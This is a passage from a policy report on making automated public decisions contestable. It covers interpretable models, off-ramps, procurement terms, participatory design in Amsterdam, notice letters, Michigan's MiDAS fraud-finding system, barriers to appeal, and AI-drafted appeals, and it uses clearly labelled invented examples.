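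Results vary with the data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says that additive models, which score each factor separately and add up the scores, do worse when many factors interact but stay competitive on data in tables, particularly small datasets. Loan and benefit data is mostly in tables. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes one modern additive model as comparable in accuracy to XGBoost. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no consistent winner at sorting cases into categories. They tested no black boxes, so their results can't settle the dispute, but they suggest that an agency should try several methods on its own data.

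A model classed as interpretable can also be unreadable. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves inside many glass-box models are so irregular that practitioners cannot check them against what they know. He restricts each part of his model to a simple shape involving at most two factors. On a diabetes dataset, his model scored 0.824, compared with 0.831 for a more complicated glass-box model and 0.825 for logistic regression. But on bicycle rentals, its typical error was about a third larger than the complicated model's.

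A slightly less accurate model may be worth choosing if people can correct more of its errors. Suppose a black-box model wrongly refuses 1,000 people a year and appeals correct 50 of those decisions, leaving 950. An interpretable model that wrongly refuses 1,050 leaves the same number if appeals correct 100. Whether successful appeals would double depends on how many people appeal and who helps them, so this argument is weak where hardly anyone challenges a refusal. Even there, auditors could use the interpretable model to find faults that affect everyone. It seems reasonable to require the developer to build an interpretable model first and show how much accuracy a black box would add.

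The comparison should include the existing process. Before Robodebt, staff did 20,000 manual reviews a year and used software only to pick the files. This was slower, but staff asked the employer before accusing the recipient.

### Planning and paying for an off-ramp

An off-ramp is a prepared way to stop using the automated system and decide by other means. Landau and colleagues want one in every system that affects individuals, but admit that using it is very hard once an agency has spent a lot on development. The agency therefore has to arrange the off-ramp early, before anyone is committed to the project. The off-ramp needs a lawful alternative procedure, staff who can run it, and an official with the authority to switch. The question of what should trigger the switch belongs to monitoring.

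Maintaining the ability to decide cases by hand also costs money, and saving on staff is often the reason for automating. Keeping the whole former workforce on standby would cancel the savings. It is cheaper to continue deciding a small share of cases by hand. An office with 10,000 applications a year could do this with 500 of them, which would keep staff in practice and let the office regularly compare their decisions with the software's.

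The Robodebt budget assumed that nearly everything would happen online. When the online system failed, the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff. It paused the system in January 2017, but only to improve it, and resumed after the Ombudsman wrongly reported that the system complied with the law.

### Australian reform by late 2026

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. It said that people should have a clear path to review, departments should explain their systems in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

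More than three years later, Australia has no such framework. A public consultation drew more than 40 submissions and ended in January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024). The government later asked the Attorney-General to lead the work as one of five AI safety priorities, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. In November 2026, *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, from the Vietnamese news service Tin Tức TTXVN, reported that there was still no date for a draft. From 10 December 2026, a narrower duty requires privacy policies to include details of automated decision-making, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) explains.

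Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. According to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would require transparency, human override for high-risk decisions and a fast right to review. A machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) adds that agencies would have to assess risks and generally could not automate discretionary judgements. The bill was still before the House in November, and Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) reports that the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was developing its own safeguards.

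Australia's newer Integrated Assessment Tool, which sets the level of home care for older people, has repeated part of the problem. The Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research group, criticised it in November because it often underestimated people's needs and assessors could not correct the result. Chaney had complained in September that the government's fix, made under pressure from the Senate, covered only "clearly incorrect" cases.

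### What the contract has to secure

Many agencies buy their systems from contractors, who may also run them. Landau and colleagues say that tenders and contracts must require contestability as a core feature of the product. A general promise to that effect would be hard to enforce, so the contract has to say who may see what. A benefits office might include terms like these, which are an illustration and not a published standard:

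1. **Logic.** The supplier gives the office the rules, model and settings behind every decision, in a form its staff can read.
2. **Data.** The supplier describes the training data and its known gaps, and identifies the information used in any individual case.
3. **Logs.** The office owns the record of each case and can obtain it within ten days.
4. **Inspection.** An independent expert acting for the office, a court or a decision subject may examine the system and run test cases.
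5. **Past versions.** The supplier keeps every version in working order for as long as anyone can challenge a decision it made.
6. **Exit.** The office keeps its data and records if it ends the contract, and the supplier helps it return to another process.

Terms 1 and 4 would have been useful in Arkansas, where it took a federal trial to get the algorithm's designer to recalculate one woman's result. Term 5 matters especially for general-purpose models that run on a supplier's computers, because by the time an appeal is heard, the supplier may have replaced the version that made the decision.

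Suppliers have reason to want secrecy, since a competitor could copy a published model and applicants might learn to game it. A confidentiality agreement with the inspecting expert addresses much of this, provided that the expert can still report errors to the person affected and to the court. Landau and colleagues go further, arguing that contractors should not be able to use trade secrecy or other intellectual property claims to obstruct a challenge. They concede that a system's logic may not help the challenger, but object to letting a property claim prevent anyone from finding out. The Houston teachers had to go to court over secrecy after the school district had already used the secret scores against them. An agency is in a much better position to secure access before it signs a contract, when it can still buy from another supplier.

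Landau and colleagues also want the US government to use its power over states and private companies to make automated decisions contestable. Federal officials approve and oversee many state-run programmes, and could make contestability a condition. They could ask the same of private companies whose products, such as credit scores, the government uses in decisions about people. When the federal Medicaid agency approved the Arkansas algorithm, it could also have asked whether anyone in the department was able to explain a cut.

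These terms help only if the agency has someone who can understand what the supplier hands over. Landau and colleagues recommend a central federal training institute, because the necessary mix of technical and legal skills is scarce and training within single agencies may be too narrow. They also recommend special training for the officials and judges who hear appeals, and formal ways for agencies to share what they learn. They advise agencies to build experience on systems that would not harm anyone if they malfunctioned. Officials at every level should understand the software's limits and be clear about its purpose, including whether it is meant to enrol more or fewer people in a programme.

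## Designing and testing with the people affected

An agency with a good contract and trained staff can still miss problems that are obvious to the people it makes decisions about. Amsterdam uses cars with cameras to check whether drivers have paid for parking. *Contestable Artificial Intelligence* (Alfrink, 2024) recounts that the city realised only after first deploying the cars that some circumstances, such as unloading at the kerb, might justify an exemption. A delivery driver could probably have pointed this out before the city issued any fines. The city has since added a human check before each fine and a website where drivers can see the photos and object.

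Landau and colleagues want agencies to involve the people affected, or their representatives, at every stage from the first discussion of a system's scope to its later updates. They would include lawyers who handle challenges in the programme, because these lawyers see its faults across many cases. They also want agencies to make a special effort to reach disabled people and people who speak little English.

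### Five features and six practices

Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, offer designers a framework of five features that make a system contestable and six practices for developing one. For a bank that decides on loans, the features might look like this:

| Feature | Example | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | A second program, run by another organisation, checks refusals and sends disagreements to a person | Developers build it in |
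| Interactive controls | A loan officer corrects a score or adds a missing fact | The bank's staff, sometimes the applicant |
| Explanations | A letter gives the reasons for a refusal and why the bank thinks they justify it | The applicant, sometimes staff |
| Intervention requests | The applicant asks a person to reconsider and argues her case | The applicant, or someone acting for her |
| Tools for scrutiny | Documents describe how the developer built the system and how well it performs | Applicants and outside groups |

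Four of the six practices belong to particular stages. While planning the system, developers anticipate harms and make contestability a condition for accepting the finished product. While designing it and choosing training data, they let the people affected argue with them about how the system should represent those people. During building and testing, they collect feedback while there is still time and money for several rounds of changes. After launch, they monitor performance and use appeals to improve the system. The other two, training users and opening the system to outside oversight, continue throughout.

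Alfrink and colleagues call the arguments at the design stage "agonistic", a term from political theory for treating conflict as normal and useful. Participants don't have to agree on every design choice, only on a procedure for settling disagreements. Alfrink and colleagues acknowledge that careless designers could use the procedure as an excuse, so their framework requires designers to account for the decisions that led to the dispute.

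The framework synthesizes other people's proposals. Alfrink and colleagues searched the academic database Scopus for papers from 2016 to 2021 on AI, contestability and design. They followed the citations, kept 19 papers, and grouped the passages that a designer could act on. Fourteen of the papers support human review, while only two support built-in safeguards. Those counts reflect what scholars wrote about, and many of the papers didn't test their proposals empirically. Alfrink and colleagues left validation to later work, so a bank can't learn from the framework whether adopting all its five features would correct more wrong refusals than adopting two.

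In a follow-up, *Envisioning Contestability Loops*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024) turned the ideas into an infographic and asked 18 practitioners in five workshops to use it to redesign an existing public system. The practitioners produced ten concept designs. The workshops tested the infographic on designers, so it remains unclear whether decision subjects would find the redesigned systems easier to challenge.

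### What Amsterdam's civil servants expected to go wrong

The framework was also the basis for a fictional system in *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023). The researchers made a two-minute video about a camera car that spots rubbish in the street and directs collection crews to it. Amsterdam had a real pilot of this kind. Their method, speculative design, means inventing a plausible product to get people talking about its consequences.

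In the video, people avoid public spaces because they feel watched, the software mistakes other objects for rubbish, and the model becomes outdated, so rubbish piles up where no crew is sent. Residents then read an explanation, contact the city, discuss the problem with an official and agree on what to do. The city labels the cars to show their purpose, discards personal data before sending anything, has a person check the images and updates the model.

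Between May and September 2022, the researchers showed this video to 17 Amsterdam civil servants who worked with AI and interviewed them about it. The civil servants were broadly sympathetic, but the researchers identified 13 obstacles from the interviews. Each concerned residents' ability to take part, democratic control or the city's own capacity.

One obstacle is what the civil servants called reporting inequality. Affluent neighbourhoods already reported more stray rubbish than poorer ones and got better service as a result. The real camera pilot was partly meant to correct this. If the city adjusted the system whenever somebody complained, the affluent neighbourhoods could regain their advantage. An agency that learns only from complaints may make its system less fair to people who don't complain, even as it becomes fairer to those who do.

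Other obstacles were more mundane. The city had no way to use residents' corrections to retrain its models. Contracts typically ran for three years, and new requirements had to wait for the next contract. Moving a successful pilot into daily use could take three to five years. One civil servant compared the likely workload to that of freedom of information requests, where staff were two years behind. Staff also struggled with the technology. One said colleagues had interpreted a score of 0.8, which measured how closely the model's outlines matched real objects, as 80% accuracy.

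Ten of the 17 interviewees worked in innovation and research, so they knew more about pilots than about daily operations. They were also giving first impressions of a short video. The researchers interviewed no residents.

### A citizens' council that advised against a welfare algorithm

Amsterdam consulted residents about Slimme Check ("Smart Check"), a system that selected welfare applications for further investigation. According to a project summary on Openresearch.amsterdam, the project team presented it at the end of 2021 to the Participatieraad, a council of up to 15 residents and representatives of interest groups that advised the city on work and welfare. The team explained the system's purpose, data and variables, shared the team's analysis of bias, and answered questions. The council then deliberated by itself.

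In March 2022 it advised the city to stop. It thought that treating age, among other things, as a risk factor for fraud was discriminatory. It also thought the city would process too much personal data to catch a small percentage of irregularities, and it objected to using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

The team responded by removing variables that might discriminate, then went ahead with a pilot in 2023. That November, the responsible alderman ended the project because he could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The elected city council agreed the following April.

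Openresearch.amsterdam credits the Participatieraad with a crucial role, which seems partly right. The council's members understood a technical system well enough to identify specific variables, and their advice changed the model. But they had asked the city to stop, and it did so only 20 months later, for reasons close to theirs.

### Testing the challenge route before launch

A panel can criticise a design, but its discussions won't show whether an ordinary applicant could get a wrong decision corrected. Landau and colleagues say that agencies must stress-test the contestability features with real-world examples before launch, and look for misunderstandings between developers and the public. They don't specify how, but one approach is to plant known errors and watch people try to contest them. The procedure and numbers here are invented.

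A benefits office prepares 50 wrong refusals, ten for each of the five sources of error described earlier, and mixes in ten correct ones so that reviewers can't do well by reversing everything. The office can easily plant some errors by putting a stranger's debt in a file, changing a rule in a test copy of the software, or recording a "refer" result as a refusal. Errors from training data and residual errors are harder to fake, so the office can use past cases that the model refuses but a thorough manual check approved, and disguise the names.

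It then pays 60 people who have claimed benefits to take one case each. They get the applicant's papers and the refusal letter, and are asked to do whatever they would do at home. Nobody tells them that they can appeal. Their challenges go to the office's usual reviewers, who don't know which files contain errors. The results for the 50 wrong refusals might be:

| Source of error | Cases | Found the route | Identified the error | Won a correction | Median days to an answer |
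|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong personal data | 10 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| Miscoded rule | 10 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 35 |
| Unsuitable training data | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Misread output | 10 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Residual error | 10 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 31 |
| All | 50 | 40 | 15 | 15 | – |

Although 80% of the testers find the appeal route, the office corrects only 30% of the wrong refusals, so a clearer letter would not help much. When someone misreads the model's output, hardly any testers work out what happened, but a reviewer who opens the file usually notices. With residual errors, six testers find the fact that the model did not take into account, but only two win, so the reviewers probably lack the authority or the willingness to consider that fact. Nobody wins a case about training data, and an audit is more likely to reveal that problem than a better appeal form.

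The office should repeat the test with welfare advocates. If the advocates win seven of the ten cases about the miscoded rule and lay people win one, the route works mainly for people with expert help. Testers could look at many cases together to find faults that no single file reveals. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) mentions workshops that used "AI Failure Cards" to help unhoused people and service providers understand and comment on the failures of a housing algorithm already in use.

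Ten cases of each kind are enough to expose a serious fault but not to measure a rate. If eight of ten testers find the route, the true rate could be from about 50% to 95%. Estimating the rate to within ten percentage points would take roughly 60 cases of each kind. The results will also overstate success, because paid testers have time set aside and are not worrying about the rent.

### Pilots on real cases

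Planted errors test the challenge route, but the office also needs to know how the system treats real applicants. Landau and colleagues call for pilots on real data in every type of community where the system will operate. They add that nobody in the pilots should be worse off than under the old system.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the city's first trial of its welfare fraud model, Slimme Check. The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators then rechecked the ones it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. After the city changed how much weight each training case received, most of that gap disappeared.

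In the live pilot that followed, a flagged applicant could face demands for bank statements, an interview or a home visit. The bias had reversed, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed. Openresearch.amsterdam, by contrast, reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

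The disagreement is hard to settle because the model replaced the old screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two directly or tell whether a particular applicant was worse off. A safer pilot would screen each case both ways and investigate only the people both methods flagged. Staff could recheck on paper the cases only the model flagged, as they did in the first trial. This takes more work per case, so the pilot would have to be small.

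An agency should test again after a repair. The reweighting, for example, was meant to correct a nationality bias, but it widened the gap in wrongful flags between full-time parents and other applicants. Landau and colleagues want a new stress test after any non-trivial modification. An office could identify such modifications by rerunning saved cases and checking whether any outcomes change. It should also retest the challenge route after rewriting the refusal letter or the reviewers' instructions, even if the software hasn't changed. Some of the planted errors should be new each time, or developers may fix only the ones they remember.

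### Whether participation gives people power

Critics say much participation is for show, and often cite Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder", which ranks forms of participation by how much power citizens get. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) places most participatory AI efforts on the rungs for informing and consulting people, well below those where citizens share control.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) gives a more encouraging picture. Of the 131 participatory AI projects it covers, 39 were led by communities and only six were public consultations. But Mushkani left out projects without a documented way for people to influence decisions, which removes many of the token ones, and warns that the collection is not a census. Even in these projects, people were mostly absent from the technical work. They helped define the problem in 85 projects, but took part in training the model in only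 16 and in developing it in nine.

The people invited to help design and test a system are often not the ones it makes decisions about. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, reviewed 37 projects and found that researchers mostly recruited the system's users or the workers who created its data. *Understanding Data Usage when Making High-Stakes Frontline Decisions in Homelessness Services* (2025) describes a careful design process, with revisions during deployment, but the design sessions were with staff. When residents do take part, some have more influence than others. *Voice to Vision* (2025) reports that when residents designed a tool for city planning, older participants with more civic experience sometimes dominated the discussions.

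Money is part of the problem, and the easier part to fix. Researchers told Kim and colleagues that funding for such projects was hard to find, and one stressed that community organisations need money to pay their staff and members. Amsterdam sometimes compensates residents for taking part. But participants can be well paid and still have no power over decisions. Critics use the term "participation washing" for projects that benefit designers at the participants' expense and manufacture consent for decisions made undemocratically. *The Right to AI* (2025) also warns that people consulted late can seldom influence the fundamental design choices. The Participatieraad gave its advice when Slimme Check was already well into development.

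Civil servants in the camera-car study saw a problem with giving such panels a veto, because participants represent only themselves and are not accountable for what they decide. Several thought elected politicians should debate whether to use AI for a decision at all. A panel's objection could instead trigger a vote by the elected council before any pilot begins, with a written reply from the agency. In Amsterdam, the vote came after real applicants had been through the pilot, and by then the Participatieraad no longer existed.

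## Notice and access to a challenge

Amsterdam's Participatieraad could object to Slimme Check because the project team had shown its members the system. Most people learn from a letter, if at all, that software helped decide something about them. Landau and colleagues call notice a prerequisite for contestability. They want agencies to notify the public before deciding to adopt an automated system, and to tell each person affected by a decision if an automated process made it in whole or in part.

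### Notice to the public

Public notice allows a systemic challenge before the system has harmed many people. Suppose a benefits office publishes its coded rules in draft, and a welfare lawyer notices that one of them misstates the law, so the office corrects it before anyone applies. If the office publishes nothing, it may wrongly refuse 300 people a year under that rule, as in the earlier example, and each of them will have to discover the error from her own refusal letter. A vague announcement, like the one Arkansas made about its home-care method, is little better than publishing nothing.

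US federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, accept comments and respond to the substantive ones. In their workshop summary, Landau and colleagues point out that adopting an AI tool has much in common with making a rule, because the tool will apply to everyone, whereas a hearing examines a single decision. They leave open whether an agency would have to publish the model itself or only explain how it works, and whether new training data would require a new notice.

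Amsterdam and several other European cities list their algorithms in public registers, with a short description, technical information and a form for comments. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes Amsterdam's entry for a model that would estimate whether a home reported to the city is an illegal holiday rental. The entry dates from 2020, and the city had not deployed the model by January 2024. Residents therefore had about three years to object before it could flag anyone, although most readers of such registers are probably journalists, lawyers and campaigners.

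### Notice to the person

Northern Express, a Michigan newspaper, reported on a woman named Martin who worked part-time while claiming unemployment benefits. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she reported half of each cheque as her weekly income. The employer had reported what she actually earned each week, and the state's computer classified the mismatch as fraud. Martin needed a year and a half to clear herself, and learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

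Landau and colleagues want a notice to be detailed enough for the person and her advocate to understand how the agency reached the decision and what she must present to contest it. In practice, the notice should state at least:

1. what the agency has decided and what it will do next, including any penalty;
2. what the software did and what a person did;
3. the facts about her that the decision rests on, and who supplied them;
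4. the rule the agency applied, and what evidence would show that the decision is wrong;
5. the deadline, the ways to reply, and whether the agency will wait for her answer before it collects any money;
6. where she can get free help, including help in other languages.

In a case like Martin's, a useless notice might read as follows (both letters here are invented):

> Our records show that you intentionally misled this agency to obtain benefits. You owe $1,840, including penalties. You may protest in writing within 30 days.

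This letter has a decision, a sum and a deadline, but the reader can't tell which weeks or which figures it concerns. All she can do is write back that she is honest. A usable notice would let her answer the actual point:

> You told us that you earned $250 in the week ending 14 March and $250 in the week ending 21 March. Your employer told us that you earned $180 and $320. Our computer system detected the difference. No member of staff has looked at your case yet, and we have not decided that you did anything wrong. We need your earnings for each week separately. If you halved a two-week pay cheque, tell us and send the payslip. Anything else that explains the difference will also help. Please reply by 30 May by phone, by post, online or at any office. We will not ask for money before we have considered your reply. The enclosed sheet, in six languages, lists free legal advisers and explains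 how to ask for more time or an interpreter.

The usable letter mentions the software in one sentence, and interviews by Yurrita and colleagues suggest that this is enough for most people. In July and August 2023, they interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to visitors, mainly in the Netherlands and Spain. Each participant read a mock letter from the city warning of a penalty of up to €21,750 for an illegal holiday rental. The letter gave them six weeks to object by phone and mentioned that an AI system had helped. Participants then saw an information sheet about the system, which included the factors that had raised their risk score, such as "Street code +3.87".

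All 21 participants mainly wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and they could not learn this from the scores. A high score for a street means that the model associates the street with illegal rentals, but it doesn't identify a rule the owner broke or give the owner anything to disprove. "There has to be a concrete reasoning behind it, just give me that reasoning," one participant said. Participants who knew little about AI were mostly uninterested in how the model worked because they could not see how to use the information. Those who had worked on AI fairness wanted to know how the developers had built and tested the model. A short letter with technical details available separately would serve both groups.

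The participants were reacting to an imagined accusation, and they were better placed to challenge it than most benefit claimants. They had homes to rent out, and many had backgrounds in computer science or engineering. Even so, many wanted an independent third party to help with a challenge and thought it unfair to have to correct the system's mistakes at all. One suggested that the city contact people and discuss the reasons before it sends any warning.

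### How MiDAS accused people of fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, flagged Martin. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the $52 million system in October 2013 with the help of private contractors. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* and an earlier opinion in the same case, MiDAS looked for discrepancies in claimants' records, decided whether they had committed fraud, and started to collect the money. Until August 2015, it could do all this without a person checking.

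In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, published on FindLaw, a federal appeals court described how MiDAS handled a flagged claim. The software sent the claimant a questionnaire with a multiple-choice question and room for a statement. It found fraud if she chose certain answers or did not reply. It then sent a notice of determination, and the finding became final if she did not protest within 30 days. The state could then refuse her new benefits, take her tax refunds or deduct money from her wages.

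Some of the discrepancies came from the same mistake as in Robodebt. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency averaged them over the weeks. In a review of cases in which staff had been involved, averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

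Many people missed their chance to respond. MiDAS examined claims from as far back as 2007, Government Technology reports, and someone back at work for years had little reason to expect a letter about unemployment benefits. The four people whose claims reached the appeals court had stopped receiving benefits before MiDAS flagged them, and lost money only months or years later. The district court found that the agency did not tell people in the questionnaires that it was accusing them of fraud. The state auditor also concluded that in 2014 the agency had not given adequate notice, so people could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

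Calling was not much help either. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the collections department dealt only with payment, and its head had no power to stop a collection. If callers asked about an appeal, staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because agency policy did not allow transfers between its toll-free numbers.

The error rate most often quoted for MiDAS, 93%, comes from the state's first review. The state examined 22,427 of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). In the larger final review, the state reversed 85% of 40,195 findings made by the computer alone and 44% of 22,589 that also involved an investigator, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment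 agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Together that is about 44,000 reversals in 62,784 cases, or 70%.

Some people still owed money after a reversal. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS was therefore wrong about fraud far more often than about overpayment. A fraud finding added large fines to the repayment.

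The final review covered only people who had not appealed. Appeals had resolved another 4,955 cases, about 7% of the combined total. Michigan offered a redetermination, a hearing before a judge, a further appeal to a commission and then the courts, but few people took even the first step. Those who did appeal usually won. Open Minds reports that appeals upheld the fraud finding only 8% of the time.

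In September 2015, a US Labor Department official told the agency's director that people must have a chance to rebut an allegation before a finding of fraud, and that an automated system may not make the finding. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the rules. Two months later the department formally concluded that the practice had violated federal regulations. By then the agency had switched off the automatic fraud findings, after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often.

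### What the accused got back

Michigan began refunding more than $20.8 million after its reviews. It also settled a federal lawsuit by making its switch to trained staff binding, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

A deadline also limited who could join *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action for damages that began in 2015. Legal News reports that in 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited the class to people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, which excluded anyone who had lost a tax refund in 2014. The parties agreed on $20 million in October 2022, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*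 (2024). Just over 3,000 people could share the money, according to *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval* by Pitt Law, which represented them. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that the agency had at first estimated that the automatic findings affected more than 40,000 people.

The courts never finally settled whether the notices met the constitutional standard. In 2021 the district court held that the questionnaires were too vague, and that the later notices explained the accusation adequately but came too late. In 2023 the appeals court ruled that two supervisors were immune from the remaining claims because no earlier case had made it clear that such a procedure was unlawful. It noted that the four plaintiffs had received notices, without ruling on whether they were adequate, and had 30 days to protest before they lost any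 money.

In a different, later complaint about access, more than 23,000 people said the agency had demanded repayment of pandemic benefits before ruling on their protests or appeals (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *New date set for final hearing in pandemic-era class action against UIA*, 2025). A judge approved a $55 million settlement in May 2025 (Ferguson, *Mich. Judge Gives Final OK To $55M Pandemic Aid Deal*, 2025).

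### From the letter to a challenge

Even with a clear letter and a working appeals desk, the recipient still has a lot to do. In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala and colleagues (2024) studied how people challenge housing decisions in two places where officials did not use algorithms. Near Chennai in India, they talked to 20 villagers from the Irula, a historically marginalised indigenous community, who were applying for land deeds. They also interviewed three people from a local charity and six officials. In the Boston area, they interviewed six people who used or sought housing assistance, two case managers, three lawyers and four housing authority staff.

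Applicants for housing near Boston generally have ten days to respond to a letter from the housing authority. For those living in shelters, where residents don't check their mail regularly, most of that time may pass before they open the letter. The authority sends certified mail, which requires a signature, but its staff doubted that everyone received their letters. One applicant had checked on her application regularly for about a decade when she learned that the authority had taken her off the list, and staff told her only to reapply.

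An applicant who reads little English depends on the person handling her file. One staff member used Google Translate for people she knew did not speak English, but nothing required her to. A disability can also make the hearing difficult. A case manager said that clients with cognitive impairments sometimes misunderstood a question and answered no when they meant yes.

A person challenging a decision also needs time and money. Landau and colleagues mention paperwork, hours taken from work or from caring for relatives, and the shortage of free legal help. The Indian villagers lost a day's income each time they travelled to a government office, and officials might claim never to have received the application. The charity's workers told families to keep copies, and asked officials to sign and date them at each visit.

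People may also be afraid to challenge a decision. Residents of one Indian village said an elected leader had pushed them down the list for housing because they had not supported him. Near Boston, people worried more about seeming ungrateful. An immigrant from El Salvador won an appeal with a case manager's help but still did not know why the authority had refused her. She said she would not appeal again because she didn't want to bother anybody.

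Finally, a person challenging a decision has to make the right argument. Disabled tenants in the United States can ask for a "reasonable accommodation", a change to the usual rules that takes account of their disability. Agencies are not supposed to insist on those words, but one lawyer said that people who describe their problem in other terms may get no help. Another lawyer contrasted tenants who only apologise with tenants whose lawyer presents a treatment plan. The authority was also more flexible about missed deadlines when a lawyer wrote. Yet most local legal services concentrated on people about to lose their housing, and fewer helped people the authority had refused.

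Karusala and colleagues conclude that to challenge a decision, people need both information and "accompaniment", their term for someone staying with the person until the problem is solved. The charity gave the researchers access to the villages, and lawyers and case managers helped recruit the applicants near Boston. The study therefore probably missed people who had managed alone or had given up without asking anyone for help. It is still good evidence about the barriers, since several of the officials described the same ones.

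Even defendants who have a lawyer can struggle to challenge evidence that comes from software. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people who work in or with US public defence, which provides lawyers for defendants who can't afford one. They asked about software that identifies faces, locates gunshots or interprets mixtures of DNA. The defenders had trouble finding out how developers had built and tested these tools, and judges and jurors tended to accept the results uncritically. Outside experts were scarce, and offices lacked the money to hire their own. Several participants complained that when a judge allowed close scrutiny of a tool, prosecutors and software companies withdrew the evidence. That may help the defendant in that case, but the tool goes unexamined and can be used in later cases.

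Heavy workloads make it even harder for public defenders to challenge these systems. Jin and Salehi cite a survey in which almost three-quarters of county defender offices exceeded the recommended number of cases per lawyer. In New Orleans, some lawyers had handled so many minor cases that they had only seven minutes for each client, which is too little time to question a DNA program. A group might be able to mount such a challenge. Some participants in the study by Yurrita and colleagues said they would challenge an algorithm itself only together with others who had received the same letter.

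### Challenges written with AI

AI tools now remove some of these barriers at almost no cost. A chatbot can translate a refusal letter, explain it in plain language and draft a reply in the terms that officials expect. American health insurance has become a prominent test case, because insurers use AI to evaluate requests for treatment and patients use it to answer refusals. *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) encourages patients to do so. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) describes how the AI can draw on a regulator's wording if the regulator has already overturned a refusal like the patient's.

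Unell cites a 2026 survey of more than 4,500 working-age Americans with private insurance, in which 21% said that they or a relative had been refused coverage in the past year. Only about half of them appealed, although appeals often succeed. Some who appealed said that their doctor or hospital had threatened to send the unpaid bill to debt collectors in the meantime, and a better letter would not solve that problem.

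Evidence on whether AI makes appeals more successful is weak and comes mostly from hospitals and clinics, which also dispute refusals. TechTarget's *FinThrive bets AI can prevent denials with new product* cites a 2025 survey in which 69% of healthcare finance leaders with AI tools reported fewer refusals or more success when they resubmitted claims. Only 14% of all respondents used AI to reduce refusals, and the survey did not compare similar appeals written with and without it. The article also reports that providers' success rate in disputing refusals on clinical grounds fell to 42.1%. None of these figures measures whether an individual patient's chances improve, or how many of the appeals that insurers, agencies and tribunals received in 2026 were written with AI.

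Landau and colleagues warned in 2024 of "out-of-control" contestability, such as bots flooding an agency with comments on a proposed rule. They presented this as a risk to be studied and gave no figures. Comments are easier to multiply than appeals because one person can submit thousands under invented names, while each appeal requires an actual decision about a real person. An agency can refuse a second appeal against the same decision, which limits the number of appeals to the number of decisions.

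That ceiling may still be far above what an office can handle. The invented benefits office refuses 10,000 applications a year, 1,500 of them wrongly. If one in ten refused applicants appeals, the office receives 1,000 appeals, including 150 from people it wrongly refused. If AI tools raise the share to one in two, it receives 5,000, including 750 from people it wrongly refused. If each appeal takes two hours to review, the work grows from 2,000 hours a year to 10,000, or from just over one full-time reviewer to about six. With no extra staff, about 4,000 appeals a year would go unanswered, including some from people with good cases.

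One response is to automate the challenge too. The Center for Health & Democracy Education Fund's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI* describes patent filings by subsidiaries of UnitedHealth Group, a large American insurer, for software that could write requests for treatment, approve or refuse them, appeal refusals and review the appeals. The Fund, which campaigns against insurers' use of AI, acknowledges that a patent doesn't show that anyone uses the technology. It wants to ban AI from making decisions that alter a patient's care, which would limit automated refusals but would not by itself provide reviewers for the appeals.

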